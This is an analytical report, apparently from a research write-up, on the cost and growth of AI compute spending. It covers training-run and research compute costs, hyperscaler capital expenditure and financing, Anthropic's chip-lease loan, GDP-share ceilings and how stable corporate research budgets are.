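The purchase price is 18 times the share of hardware cost. The share is probably somewhat too low because it leaves out interest and assumes that the chips are never idle, though the assumption that buildings last only five years partly offsets this. Rent has to cover interest, idle time and the owner's profit, which helps explain why it is 1.4 to 2.8 times the share. In 2018, Carey guessed at a much wider gap, with Google's internal costs at a tenth of its public prices.

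The purchase price of the hardware should be compared with a limit on capital expenditure, and rent or a share of the hardware cost with a limit on yearly expenses. At 3.5-fold growth, comparing the purchase price with a yearly research budget makes the money seem to run out 2.3 years earlier than it does.

Rent is the natural measure of cost for OpenAI and Anthropic, which train many of the leading models but own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. That company pays the full price at the start, and Anthropic pays it off gradually through the lease.

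The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. This is within the rental range for the example above. (It happens to match the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, but that sum covers all the models OpenAI released over a year.)

That figure does not fit easily with Epoch AI's growth rate for costs. If costs had risen 3.5-fold a year from the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser favored for GPT-3, they would have passed $500 million in early 2024 and reached nearly $6 billion by early 2026. The figure and the growth rate could both be roughly right if costs rose quickly until early 2024 and have risen little since, which would be consistent with what happened to GPT-5. But part of the gap could come from the choice of models or from different ways of pricing them.

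### Research compute

Before a company starts a final training run, it tests ideas in smaller experiments, generates artificial training data, and often trains models it never releases. This work uses most of the research compute at every company for which analysts have made an estimate.

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on press reports that the company had spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving customers, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized over multiple years". The $1 billion was therefore only one year's share of a larger cost. If OpenAI spread that cost over two years, the full amount was $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute, and serving customers brings the total to about $7 billion. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI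 released between April 2024 and March 2025. Together, these runs cost about a tenth of the research compute total.

One company's spending in one year may have been unusual, but figures for two smaller Chinese developers became available in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final runs had cost. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, reasoning that a company pays for a model's research some months before release. To see how uncertain the result was, they drew 50,000 random combinations of utilization and rental price from the ranges above, applying the same price and utilization to all models in each draw.

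| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent between about $3.40 and $9.40 on other research compute for every dollar they spent on final runs. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's research compute spending falls to 12.2 percent, but that is too low, because Denain and Wu could remove the final runs of these models but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers rented computing but leaves out hardware it owns.

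These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because engineers work hard to keep chips busy during them, while experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. Such companies can read about methods that work, study a leading model's behavior, or train on its output, so they could put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax is consistent with this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai is not, since the share of its compute that went to final runs is close to OpenAI's. A comparison of three companies with wide margins of error cannot show whether the idea is right, but it does make it unlikely that OpenAI's low share in 2024 was a fluke.

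The growth of research compute is harder to measure. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 update. That is roughly three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If spending followed the same split, research compute cost about $8 billion that year, 1.7 times as much as in 2024, while total compute spending grew 2.4-fold. Research's share of spending fell from about 70 percent in 2024 to about half in 2025 because most of the added spending went to serving customers.

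The 1.7 is a rough figure for one company in one year and may not hold for 2026. If OpenAI still divides its compute evenly, it will spend about $25 billion on research compute this year, three times as much as in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports, which imply that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Better figures may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how AI developers allocate their compute.

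### Total compute spending

Total spending is easier to measure, because a company that sells shares to the public has to report its expenses. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.334 billion of the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). You finds about the same pace, fourfold a year, from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. The press figures for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, about 16 times the $433 million of 2023, which is also about fourfold a year.

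At close to $40 billion a year, Anthropic gets through $500 million, the price of a frontier training run, in less than five days.

Spending has grown much faster within 2026. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and the first-quarter cost works out to about $3.3 billion. By the third quarter it reached $9.9 billion. Spending thus tripled in half a year, a rate that would mean almost ninefold growth over a full year.

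Some of that increase came from higher prices. About $5 billion of the third-quarter expense was for compute under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元* (2026), a brief item on the Chinese business news site TMTPost. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing describes such compute as costing "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. If it cost, for example, twice as much, the $5 billion bought only as much compute as $2.5 billion would have under multi-year contracts, and Anthropic's total spending at multi-year contract prices rose to $7.4 billion instead of $9.9 billion. A company that needs chips quickly can therefore increase its spending considerably faster than its compute.

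Anthropic expects to replace this expensive capacity with cheaper long-term leases as new data centers open. That could slow the growth in its spending for a while without slowing the growth in its compute.

News about AI companies also mentions much larger sums, but these are usually commitments for future years. The first version of Anthropic's filing listed $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, under contracts some of which last up to 20 years. A week later, the amended version put the company's spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for the same purposes. These contracts show that Anthropic plans to keep growing, but the amounts don't measure its current spending.

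OpenAI's total spending has grown about threefold a year, by You's estimate. The company's disclosures of how much electric power its computing capacity draws provide a separate check. That figure also roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work with the same power, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold over those two years, or roughly fourfold a year. If spending grew threefold and computing power fourfold, price-performance improved by a little under 1.4-fold a year, not far from the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI found for AI chips in general. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere between 1.3 million and 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

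A company's computing total depends on what an analyst includes. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own computers, and analysts must judge whether to count that computing as OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue from these sales until the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and has received none since.

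The difficulty is greater for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory because their parent companies also use the chips for other products and, in Google's case, rent them to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. Growth rates for total spending therefore come from two fast-growing companies that rent nearly all their computing, and may not apply to the rest of the industry.

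The table gives the most recent figures for each measure.

| Measure | Present level | Yearly growth in spending | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About $500 million (early 2026) | 3.5-fold since 2020 by Epoch AI's trend, but about 2.3-fold from GPT-3 to the early 2026 estimate | Low. Companies rarely publish the compute of their latest models, and the price of a known amount of compute can vary almost fivefold. |
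| Research compute | OpenAI: $5 billion in 2024, about $8 billion in 2025. Anthropic: about $4 billion in 2025 | About 1.7-fold at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025 | Low to moderate. The levels come from press reports, and the growth rate covers one company over one year. |
| Total compute spending | Anthropic: close to $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026). OpenAI: about $50 billion planned for 2026 | About fourfold at Anthropic, threefold at OpenAI | High for Anthropic, which reports its expenses to regulators. Moderate for OpenAI, whose 2026 figure is a plan. |

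## Setting the ceiling on what can be spent

Carey set the ceiling on private spending at the research budget of a large technology company, and the ceiling on government spending at 1 percent of US GDP. Three other ceilings lie between these: the cash a company's operations bring in, that cash plus what the company can raise from lenders and shareholders, and the combined spending of several companies. Which one applies depends on who pays for the compute and whether they rent or buy the chips.

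### One firm's research budget

A research budget limits a year's expenses, so it applies to the cost of renting chips or to a run's share of the hardware cost, not to the full cost of buying the chips. Carey treated the whole budget as the ceiling, which assumes that the company would give up all its other research for a year. If the budget also stays roughly constant, a possibility that Crox raised in *On AI and Compute*, this is the lowest ceiling of all.

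It suits a company that pays for research out of its sales and has to show its shareholders a profit, but it is much less suited to a young AI company. OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year by February 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company plans to spend about twice that on compute this year. Even if its revenue has grown a lot since February, investors probably have to cover part of this spending, so its research budget depends on how much they will put in.

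### Operating cash flow

If a company doesn't borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, its capital expenditure can't exceed its operating cash flow, the cash that its operations bring in. The hyperscalers used to come close to funding their capital expenditure this way. In fiscal 2024, their new debt equaled only 9 percent of it, according to FactSet (2026).

Spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta has now reached this ceiling. The four companies expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In January they had planned about $640 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their free cash flow over the preceding twelve months was $62 billion, down 70 percent from $209 billion the year before.

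Epoch AI has estimated when capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow at these four companies and Oracle combined. It took both figures from the companies' reports to the SEC and fitted a constant growth rate to each over the twelve quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23 percent a year and capital expenditure about 70 percent, so the ratio of capital expenditure to operating cash flow grew 38 percent a year. On the fitted trends, capital expenditure was about a third of operating cash flow at the start of the period and equals it around the third quarter of 2026.

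The date is approximate. Starting the cash flow trend at different dates, as early as the first quarter of 2022, puts the crossing anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter, because some companies collect much of their cash at the end of the year. The estimate also leaves out finance leases, which give a company long-term use of equipment with little cash paid at signing.

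| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 | When capital expenditure overtakes operating cash flow on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Not among Fitzgerald's four | Not among Fitzgerald's four | Already has |
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative | About mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
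| Meta | $135–145 billion | Negative | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Positive | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet and Meta ran short of cash earlier than the trend implied. Alphabet's free cash flow was already minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). One or two quarters can mislead, and Alphabet's third quarter included a European Commission fine and a large bill for inventory. Amazon's shortage has lasted longer, with free cash flow falling from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

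The four companies' combined third-quarter results fit Epoch AI's estimate well. Their twelve-month free cash flow fell by $88 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so free cash flow in the third quarter was $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. If that earlier quarter was close to the quarterly average for its year, about $52 billion, the four companies had negative free cash flow of about $36 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

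Epoch AI's projection doesn't allow for the new data centers earning enough to make cash flow grow faster. There is some sign of this. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 percent. But so far, the additional revenue has not kept pace with the investment. Google's search business, which is about twice the size of its cloud business, grew only 12 percent, and Alphabet's operating income fell slightly from the second quarter to the third.

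### What capital expenditure pays for

The $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend this year is about 1,460 times the $500 million cost of a frontier training run. That ratio greatly exaggerates how far training can grow, because most of the $730 billion pays for other things, and because the ratio compares the price of buying hardware with the cost of renting it for a few months.

Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter. At Alphabet, 35 percent of spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers, and the rest to servers and networking equipment. FactSet expects computing equipment to make up about 60 percent of the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. Much of that equipment will serve customers.

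A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes:

- Computing equipment, at 60 percent of $730 billion, comes to about $440 billion.
- If half of it went to research, the share at OpenAI in 2025, that would be $220 billion.
- If a tenth of the research equipment's time went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs would use $22 billion worth of hardware.
- Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so the runs would use up about $3.7 billion of this hardware a year.

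That is only about seven times the cost of a frontier run, and it covers four companies. It is too low to be a ceiling, since equipment bought in earlier years is also available and companies could give more of their computing to training. If final runs took all the research computing, the multiple would be 73, still only a twentieth of the 1,460 from the simple comparison.

The equipment's lifetime also affects how much of the spending goes to replacements. Some investors believe that AI chips will be useful for only three or four years. FactSet disagrees for now, because rental and second-hand prices for older chips have held up well, but it expects a growing share of capital expenditure to go to replacing worn-out or outdated hardware. While purchases grow 70 percent a year, replacing six-year-old equipment at its original cost takes only about 4 percent of the year's spending. If growth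 slowed to 20 percent for long enough, replacement would take a third of spending, or almost half if equipment lasted only four years.

### Borrowing and selling shares

A company that has used up its operating cash flow can still borrow or sell new shares. The amount it can raise depends on how much lenders and investors think they will get back, so this ceiling can rise or fall quickly.

The hyperscalers have begun to rely on outside financing. In the year to mid-2026, the five companies took on new debt equal to 32 percent of their capital expenditure, and their total debt reached about $700 billion. In June, Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion by selling shares, the largest such deal by a listed company. About $45 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI infrastructure, and most of the rest was to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

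Four of the five can probably borrow a good deal more. According to FactSet, each owes about one year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), or less. Rating agencies would typically downgrade them if their debt minus cash reached 1 to 1.5 times EBITDA, and all four are well below that. Oracle, the exception, owes much more relative to its earnings.

How long this lasts depends on how fast capital expenditure grows. Suppose the five companies' capital expenditure overtakes their operating cash flow when both are about $700 billion a year. If Epoch AI's two trends continued, the companies would need about $150 billion of outside money in the first year after that, $610 billion in the second and $1.5 trillion in the third. The total for the first two years would exceed all the debt they had in mid-2026.

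Spending may grow more slowly than that. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies are likely to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, up about 37 percent. If the five hyperscalers' spending grew at that rate, they would need only about $220 billion from outside over two years. They could raise that without much difficulty, but their spending would be growing at roughly half its former rate.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

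A frontier lab has far less cash than a hyperscaler, so outside money matters more to it. The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips shows how a company can get hardware that it couldn't have paid for itself. As Epoch AI explains, the arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to leasing the chips for five years.
2. On the strength of those future payments, AI XPV Platform, the company set up to buy the chips, borrows from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
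3. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the equipment they could claim.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems are installed, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then makes up any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

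Keeping the chips, the lease and the debt in a separate company lets investors see exactly what they are lending against. It also lets Broadcom support the deal without providing the money upfront.

The investors hold three kinds of debt:

| Debt | Amount | Broadcom's guarantee | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
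| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The 2.75-point difference between A2 and B overstates the value of the guarantee, because A2 investors also get their money back before B investors do. The guarantee has a modest effect on Anthropic's costs. If Anthropic repaid the loan in equal yearly payments, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year at 6 percent interest and about $8.8 billion at 8.5 percent. The guarantee may matter more for the size of the loan, since without it investors might not have lent the full $34.5 billion at anything close to 8.5 percent.

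The lease raises the ceiling on what Anthropic can spend because it needs about $8 billion a year instead of $34.5 billion upfront. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026. Investors who arranged much of the financing early in 2026 were lending against revenue Anthropic did not yet have.

Anthropic also needs buildings for the chips. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centers at five sites, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders still bear some of the risk, and they charge 7.75 percent on the $3.2 billion loan for the Lake Mariner site.

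### Whether lenders can keep up

Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors supplied nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, and they took some of the risk without a guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. If successful deals reassure investors, later ones could be larger and cheaper.

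That is good evidence about the near future, but it doesn't show that the structure can support much faster growth for long. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $690 billion, about as much as the five hyperscalers together owed in mid-2026. The guarantees also come from a small group of companies. Forlini reports that Anthropic could receive $42 billion in financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon and Google already have negative free cash flow. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing, buy its models and compete with it.

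A guarantee from such a company is worth least when investors most need it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its lease payments while Broadcom sold fewer chips and Google's cloud business earned less. The chips securing the loan would also lose value. One guarantor could easily cover a problem that affected only Anthropic, but an industry-wide fall in demand would trigger many guarantees at once.

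Most of these companies have also committed a large part of their future cash. At the end of the third quarter, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in obligations such as leases that hadn't started. The total is more than five times its planned investment this year, though it covers energy and inventory as well as computing. In July, FactSet estimated that the five hyperscalers had about $820 billion in lease commitments that did not yet count as debt. Under one new program alone, Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year before interest.

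Long-term commitments help companies grow now, because suppliers can build and lenders can lend on the promise of future payments. In later years, those payments use money that could have gone to further growth. If revenue has risen as expected by then, the companies can sign still larger contracts, but they owe the payments either way.

Oracle has come closest to the limit of what outside investors will fund. Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and it has $169 billion of debt. On October 28, 2026, it promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing existing debt. Five days later, it announced share and bond sales that used up the entire amount (Ehsan, 2026, *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*).

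Oracle's new 20-year bonds pay 8.65 percent interest, compared with 6.55 percent on similar bonds in February. Interest rates had risen generally, but the extra interest investors demanded over government bonds also rose by 1.45 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on the bond. S&P now rates Oracle one step above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers.

The cap is a promise that Oracle could break. With its fiscal 2026 results, Oracle said it didn't expect to issue more debt in the calendar year, but it sold $10 billion of bonds in November. It also has other ways to pay for hardware. Customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion worth, and Oracle said in November that financing from its suppliers was in place and that it had all the money it needed for its contract with OpenAI. But customers that prepay have to find the money themselves, so prepayment moves part of the financing problem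 from Oracle to companies like OpenAI.

Oracle is much weaker financially than the other hyperscalers, so its difficulties don't mean that Microsoft or Alphabet is about to run out of credit. But they do suggest how the ceiling would take effect. Lenders rarely refuse all at once; they charge more, until the company decides that further growth isn't worth the cost of borrowing.

### Several firms together

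The combined spending of several companies is the right ceiling for a project that pools their chips. It also applies in part to a lab that rents from many suppliers, because no single supplier's budget limits how much the lab can rent. Anthropic, for example, gets its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed contracts with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of additional computing through 2029.

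But other labs rent from the same suppliers, and the suppliers need computing power for their own products. Adding the labs' spending to the hyperscalers' also counts some money twice. When OpenAI rents a data center from Oracle, Oracle's capital expenditure already includes the cost of the equipment.

Pooling companies' computing would raise the ceiling for the largest project, but only once. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a single organization in control of the United States' AI computing would have four to five times as much as the largest existing project. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase equals about one year of growth. Rival companies have little reason to pool their computing voluntarily, so such a project would probably need government backing.

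### A share of national income

The loosest ceiling is a share of a country's yearly output. It applies if a government treats AI as a national priority, or if private investors together move a large part of the economy's resources into it. Carey's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP came to $200 billion in 2018. The Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) puts US GDP at a yearly rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, so 1 percent is now $330 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised third-quarter growth upward, but this adds only about $50 billion to total GDP.

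Analysts disagree about how much the great government projects of the past cost:

| Project | Share of a year's US GDP | The same share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year (Berg and Ho) | 0.4% | $132 billion |
| NASA in the peak year of Apollo (Carey) | about 0.5% | $165 billion |
| NASA in the peak year of Apollo (Berg and Ho) | 0.8% | $264 billion |
| Manhattan Project, total cost (Carey) | nearly 1% | $330 billion |
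| Apollo, yearly cost (Lohn and Musser) | 2.2% | $726 billion |
| Four hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure, 2026 | 2.2% | $730 billion |

The two figures for the Manhattan Project are consistent, because Carey's source divided three years of spending by the GDP of 1945 alone. That works out to about a third of a percent of GDP a year. Carey's 1 percent is therefore a reasonable limit for a one-time project but too high for yearly spending on the same scale.

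Private companies now spend more than the limits most of these comparisons imply for a government. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure this year is 5.5 times the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending, scaled to today, and nearly three times Berg and Ho's figure for Apollo. Some of it goes to other countries and to purposes other than AI, but computing equipment makes up 60 percent of the total and alone exceeds Carey's 1 percent.

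Berg and Ho calculated that a national AI project investing $244 billion a year for three years could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. The run would last only 100 days, or about 5 percent of the chips' six-year working life. The four hyperscalers already invest about three times the project's annual budget. A government could therefore do more by pooling existing computing than by matching the old projects' budgets.

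Past projects don't show how large a share of national income AI could eventually take. In a Brookings paper's central scenario, US spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63 percent of GDP through 2032, a larger share than in two earlier infrastructure booms (summarized in EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026). That would be about $1.2 trillion a year at today's GDP.

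At recent growth rates, spending would soon exceed even that share. US GDP rose about 6 percent over the past year, including inflation. If the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure kept growing 70 percent a year, it would rise from 2.2 percent of GDP in 2026 to 5.7 percent in 2028 and 9 percent in 2029. At 37 percent a year, it would reach 3.7 percent in 2028 and 4.8 percent in 2029.

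## Whether firms keep their research budgets constant

Crox treated the estimate of 2.5 more years as an upper bound because companies might keep their research budgets roughly constant and be reluctant to move money from other research to AI.

Crox noted in a footnote that this argument assumes corporate bureaucracy slows the movement of money between projects, and that it fails if firms are willing to keep raising their total research budgets. Crox also pointed out that Amazon and Google were both raising theirs at the time. Crox had used the size of these two companies to get the 2.5 years, so the premise was already doubtful for the firms that mattered most.

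### Three meanings of "constant"

A company's research budget can be constant in dollars, so that $20 billion this year is followed by $20 billion next year. It can be a constant share of revenue and grow as fast as sales. Or it can adjust slowly, so that it can eventually reach any size but grows by only a modest fraction each year.

Even a modest budget increase can delay cuts to other research. Fernway, the invented firm, has a research budget of $25 million, and at Carey's rates its next annual training run will cost $4.6 million to $7.3 million more than this year's $1 million run. A 20 percent budget increase would add $5 million, enough to cover all of the extra training cost at the slower rate and about two-thirds of it at the faster one.

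Raising the budget helps for about a year. A second increase of 20 percent brings the budget to $36 million, but the run then costs $32 million to $68 million. That leaves at most $4 million for Fernway's other research, which used to get $24 million.

### Why research budgets move slowly

Companies' research spending varies less from year to year than their spending on buildings and equipment. Hall (2002), in *The Financing of Research and Development*, attributes this mainly to wages. At least half of research spending typically goes to wages for highly educated scientists and engineers, and part of what they know exists only in their heads. A company that lays them off loses some of the knowledge it has paid for, so it tries to keep research spending steady through good years and bad.

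Rebuilding a research team is expensive. New researchers need to learn a great deal that is specific to the firm, and those who left can take valuable knowledge to competitors. Companies also prefer to pay for research with their own cash because it is hard to borrow for. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a project will succeed, companies don't want to reveal their ideas, and an unfinished project is worth little to a lender who seizes it.

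Himmelberg and Petersen (1991), in *R&D and Internal Finance*, measured how closely research spending followed cash flow at 179 small American companies in four high-tech industries from 1983 to 1987. The average company had 237 employees at the start, and most paid no dividends and borrowed little. In a simple comparison of each company's good and bad years, 10 percent more cash flow went with about 3.6 percent more research spending and 8.3 percent more physical investment.

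The simple comparison mixes temporary and lasting changes in cash flow. If a company ignores a one-year windfall but hires researchers when its income rises permanently, averaging the two makes research spending look less responsive than it is. When Himmelberg and Petersen corrected for this, a 10 percent rise in cash flow was associated with a 6.7 percent rise in research spending, close to the 8.2 percent they found for physical investment. This result supports the view that firms adjust their research budgets slowly and contradicts the view that they keep them constant in dollars, because these companies raised research spending once they had reason to think the money would last.

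Large companies may behave differently. According to Himmelberg and Petersen, earlier studies of large firms had mostly found no link between cash and research, probably because these firms usually had more cash than they needed for investment. Hall's review describes the later evidence as mixed. Her 1992 study of a very large sample of American manufacturers found a strong link, but a study of large British and German manufacturers found that research at the German firms did not respond to changes in cash flow.

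Companies can also save money in good years to protect research in bad ones. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, estimate that young firms used cash reserves to reduce swings in their research spending by about 75 percent during the boom and bust in new share sales between 1998 and 2002. Companies with easier access to finance seem to have kept research steady without holding extra cash.

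Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, found that young high-tech firms spent significantly more on research when they had more cash flow or raised more money by selling shares, but found no significant effect at mature firms. The effect at young firms was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the young firms much more than the mature ones, so these findings give little reason to expect their budgets to stay constant while investors are eager to fund them.

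### Whether compute behaves like salaries

Few of the reasons for steady research spending apply to chips. A lab that stops renting chips loses no knowledge and can rent others later. If it buys chips, it can resell them or borrow against them. The studies of research smoothing therefore become a worse guide as compute takes up more of the research budget.

How companies buy other equipment may be more informative. Among the firms Himmelberg and Petersen studied, physical investment within a company had eight times the year-to-year variance of research spending. Companies were willing to expand quickly when they had the money and to stop buying when they did not.

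Brown and Petersen, in *Which Investments Do Firms Protect*, found that during the financial crisis, firms with research programs typically cut investment in buildings and equipment far more severely than research. These firms spent their cash reserves to protect research but not physical investment, and some apparently let their stock of equipment shrink to keep research stable. If companies treat chips as equipment, their spending on compute can grow much faster than a traditional research budget, but it may also be among the first things they cut when money runs short.

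Long-term contracts make compute less flexible than this comparison implies, because a lab owes the rent even if it no longer needs the chips.

### Research spending at four large companies

Alphabet and Amazon have increased their research budgets in dollars since 2017, the year of Carey's figures. Alphabet's research expense had reached $61.1 billion by 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). Amazon (2026) reports $108.5 billion for its nearest equivalent, an item called technology and infrastructure. Alphabet's 2021 figures in the table are from edgar.tools, a website that compiles data from company filings.

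| Company | Research expense | Average yearly growth | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $16.6 billion in 2017, $31.6 billion in 2021, $61.1 billion in 2025 | 18% since 2017 | 12% in 2021, 15% in 2025 |
| Amazon (technology and infrastructure) | $22.6 billion in 2017, $88.5 billion in 2024, $108.5 billion in 2025 | 22% since 2017 | 14% in 2024, 15% in 2025 |
| Meta | $24.7 billion in 2021, $43.9 billion in 2024, $57.4 billion in 2025 | 24% since 2021 | 21% in 2021, 27% in 2024, 29% in 2025 |
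| Microsoft (years ending in June) | $29.5 billion in 2024, $32.5 billion in 2025, $35.6 billion in 2026 | 10% since 2024 | 12% in 2024, 11% in 2026 |

Amazon's figure covers much more than research. It includes depreciation, rent and electricity costs for the data centers behind Amazon's cloud business, and the pay of staff who maintain its online stores. Amazon attributes the figure's 23 percent rise in 2025 mainly to infrastructure. The growth therefore partly reflects computing sold to customers, and probably overstates how fast Amazon's research budget has grown.

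Microsoft comes closest to spending a constant share of its revenue on research. It spent 12 percent in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, and the share then fell to 11 percent. Microsoft includes the cost of AI training in its research expense, and lists computing capacity first among the reasons that expense rose 9 percent in fiscal 2026. It has also supported AI research outside its research budget by investing in OpenAI. In fiscal 2025, it separately recorded $4.8 billion in losses on that investment, equal to 15 percent of its research expense.

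Meta has departed furthest from a constant share. In 2022 its research expense rose 43 percent while its revenue fell 1 percent, according to edgar.tools. Research spending as a share of revenue rose from 21 to 30 percent and has stayed above 26 percent since. Part of this money went to virtual-reality and wearable devices, so AI can't account for the whole increase. Still, it shows that a mature company can raise its research budget sharply without any growth in sales.

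Meta's costs are again growing much faster than its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was 28 percent higher than a year earlier, but its total costs were 55 percent higher, so its operating income fell (Meta, 2026). Its finance chief had expected infrastructure to add most to cost growth in 2026, followed by employee pay, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025).

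Research expense also lags behind spending on hardware. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, but its research expense rose by only $11.8 billion. Of that increase, $6.9 billion was for staff, including a charge related to its self-driving car company Waymo, and $2.4 billion was for depreciation. Alphabet's total depreciation in 2025 was $21.1 billion, less than a quarter of its capital expenditure. As more of the new hardware comes into use, depreciation will raise research expense for several years, even if Alphabet stops increasing its purchases.

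AI is taking a larger share of Alphabet's research budget as well. Alphabet does not assign certain costs, mainly those of shared AI research, to any of its businesses. These costs grew 59 percent in 2025, to $16.8 billion. Even if all of them count as research expense, other research spending grew about 14 percent. Individual projects may have had their funding cut, but Alphabet's research budget grew enough for it to spend far more on AI without cutting its total spending on other research.

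The two companies could have afforded larger increases. Microsoft spent $43.7 billion on dividends and share buybacks in fiscal 2026, more than its research expense, and Alphabet bought back $45.4 billion of its own shares in 2025. Alphabet's free cash flow has since turned negative, so it now has less room to raise its research budget without borrowing or selling shares.

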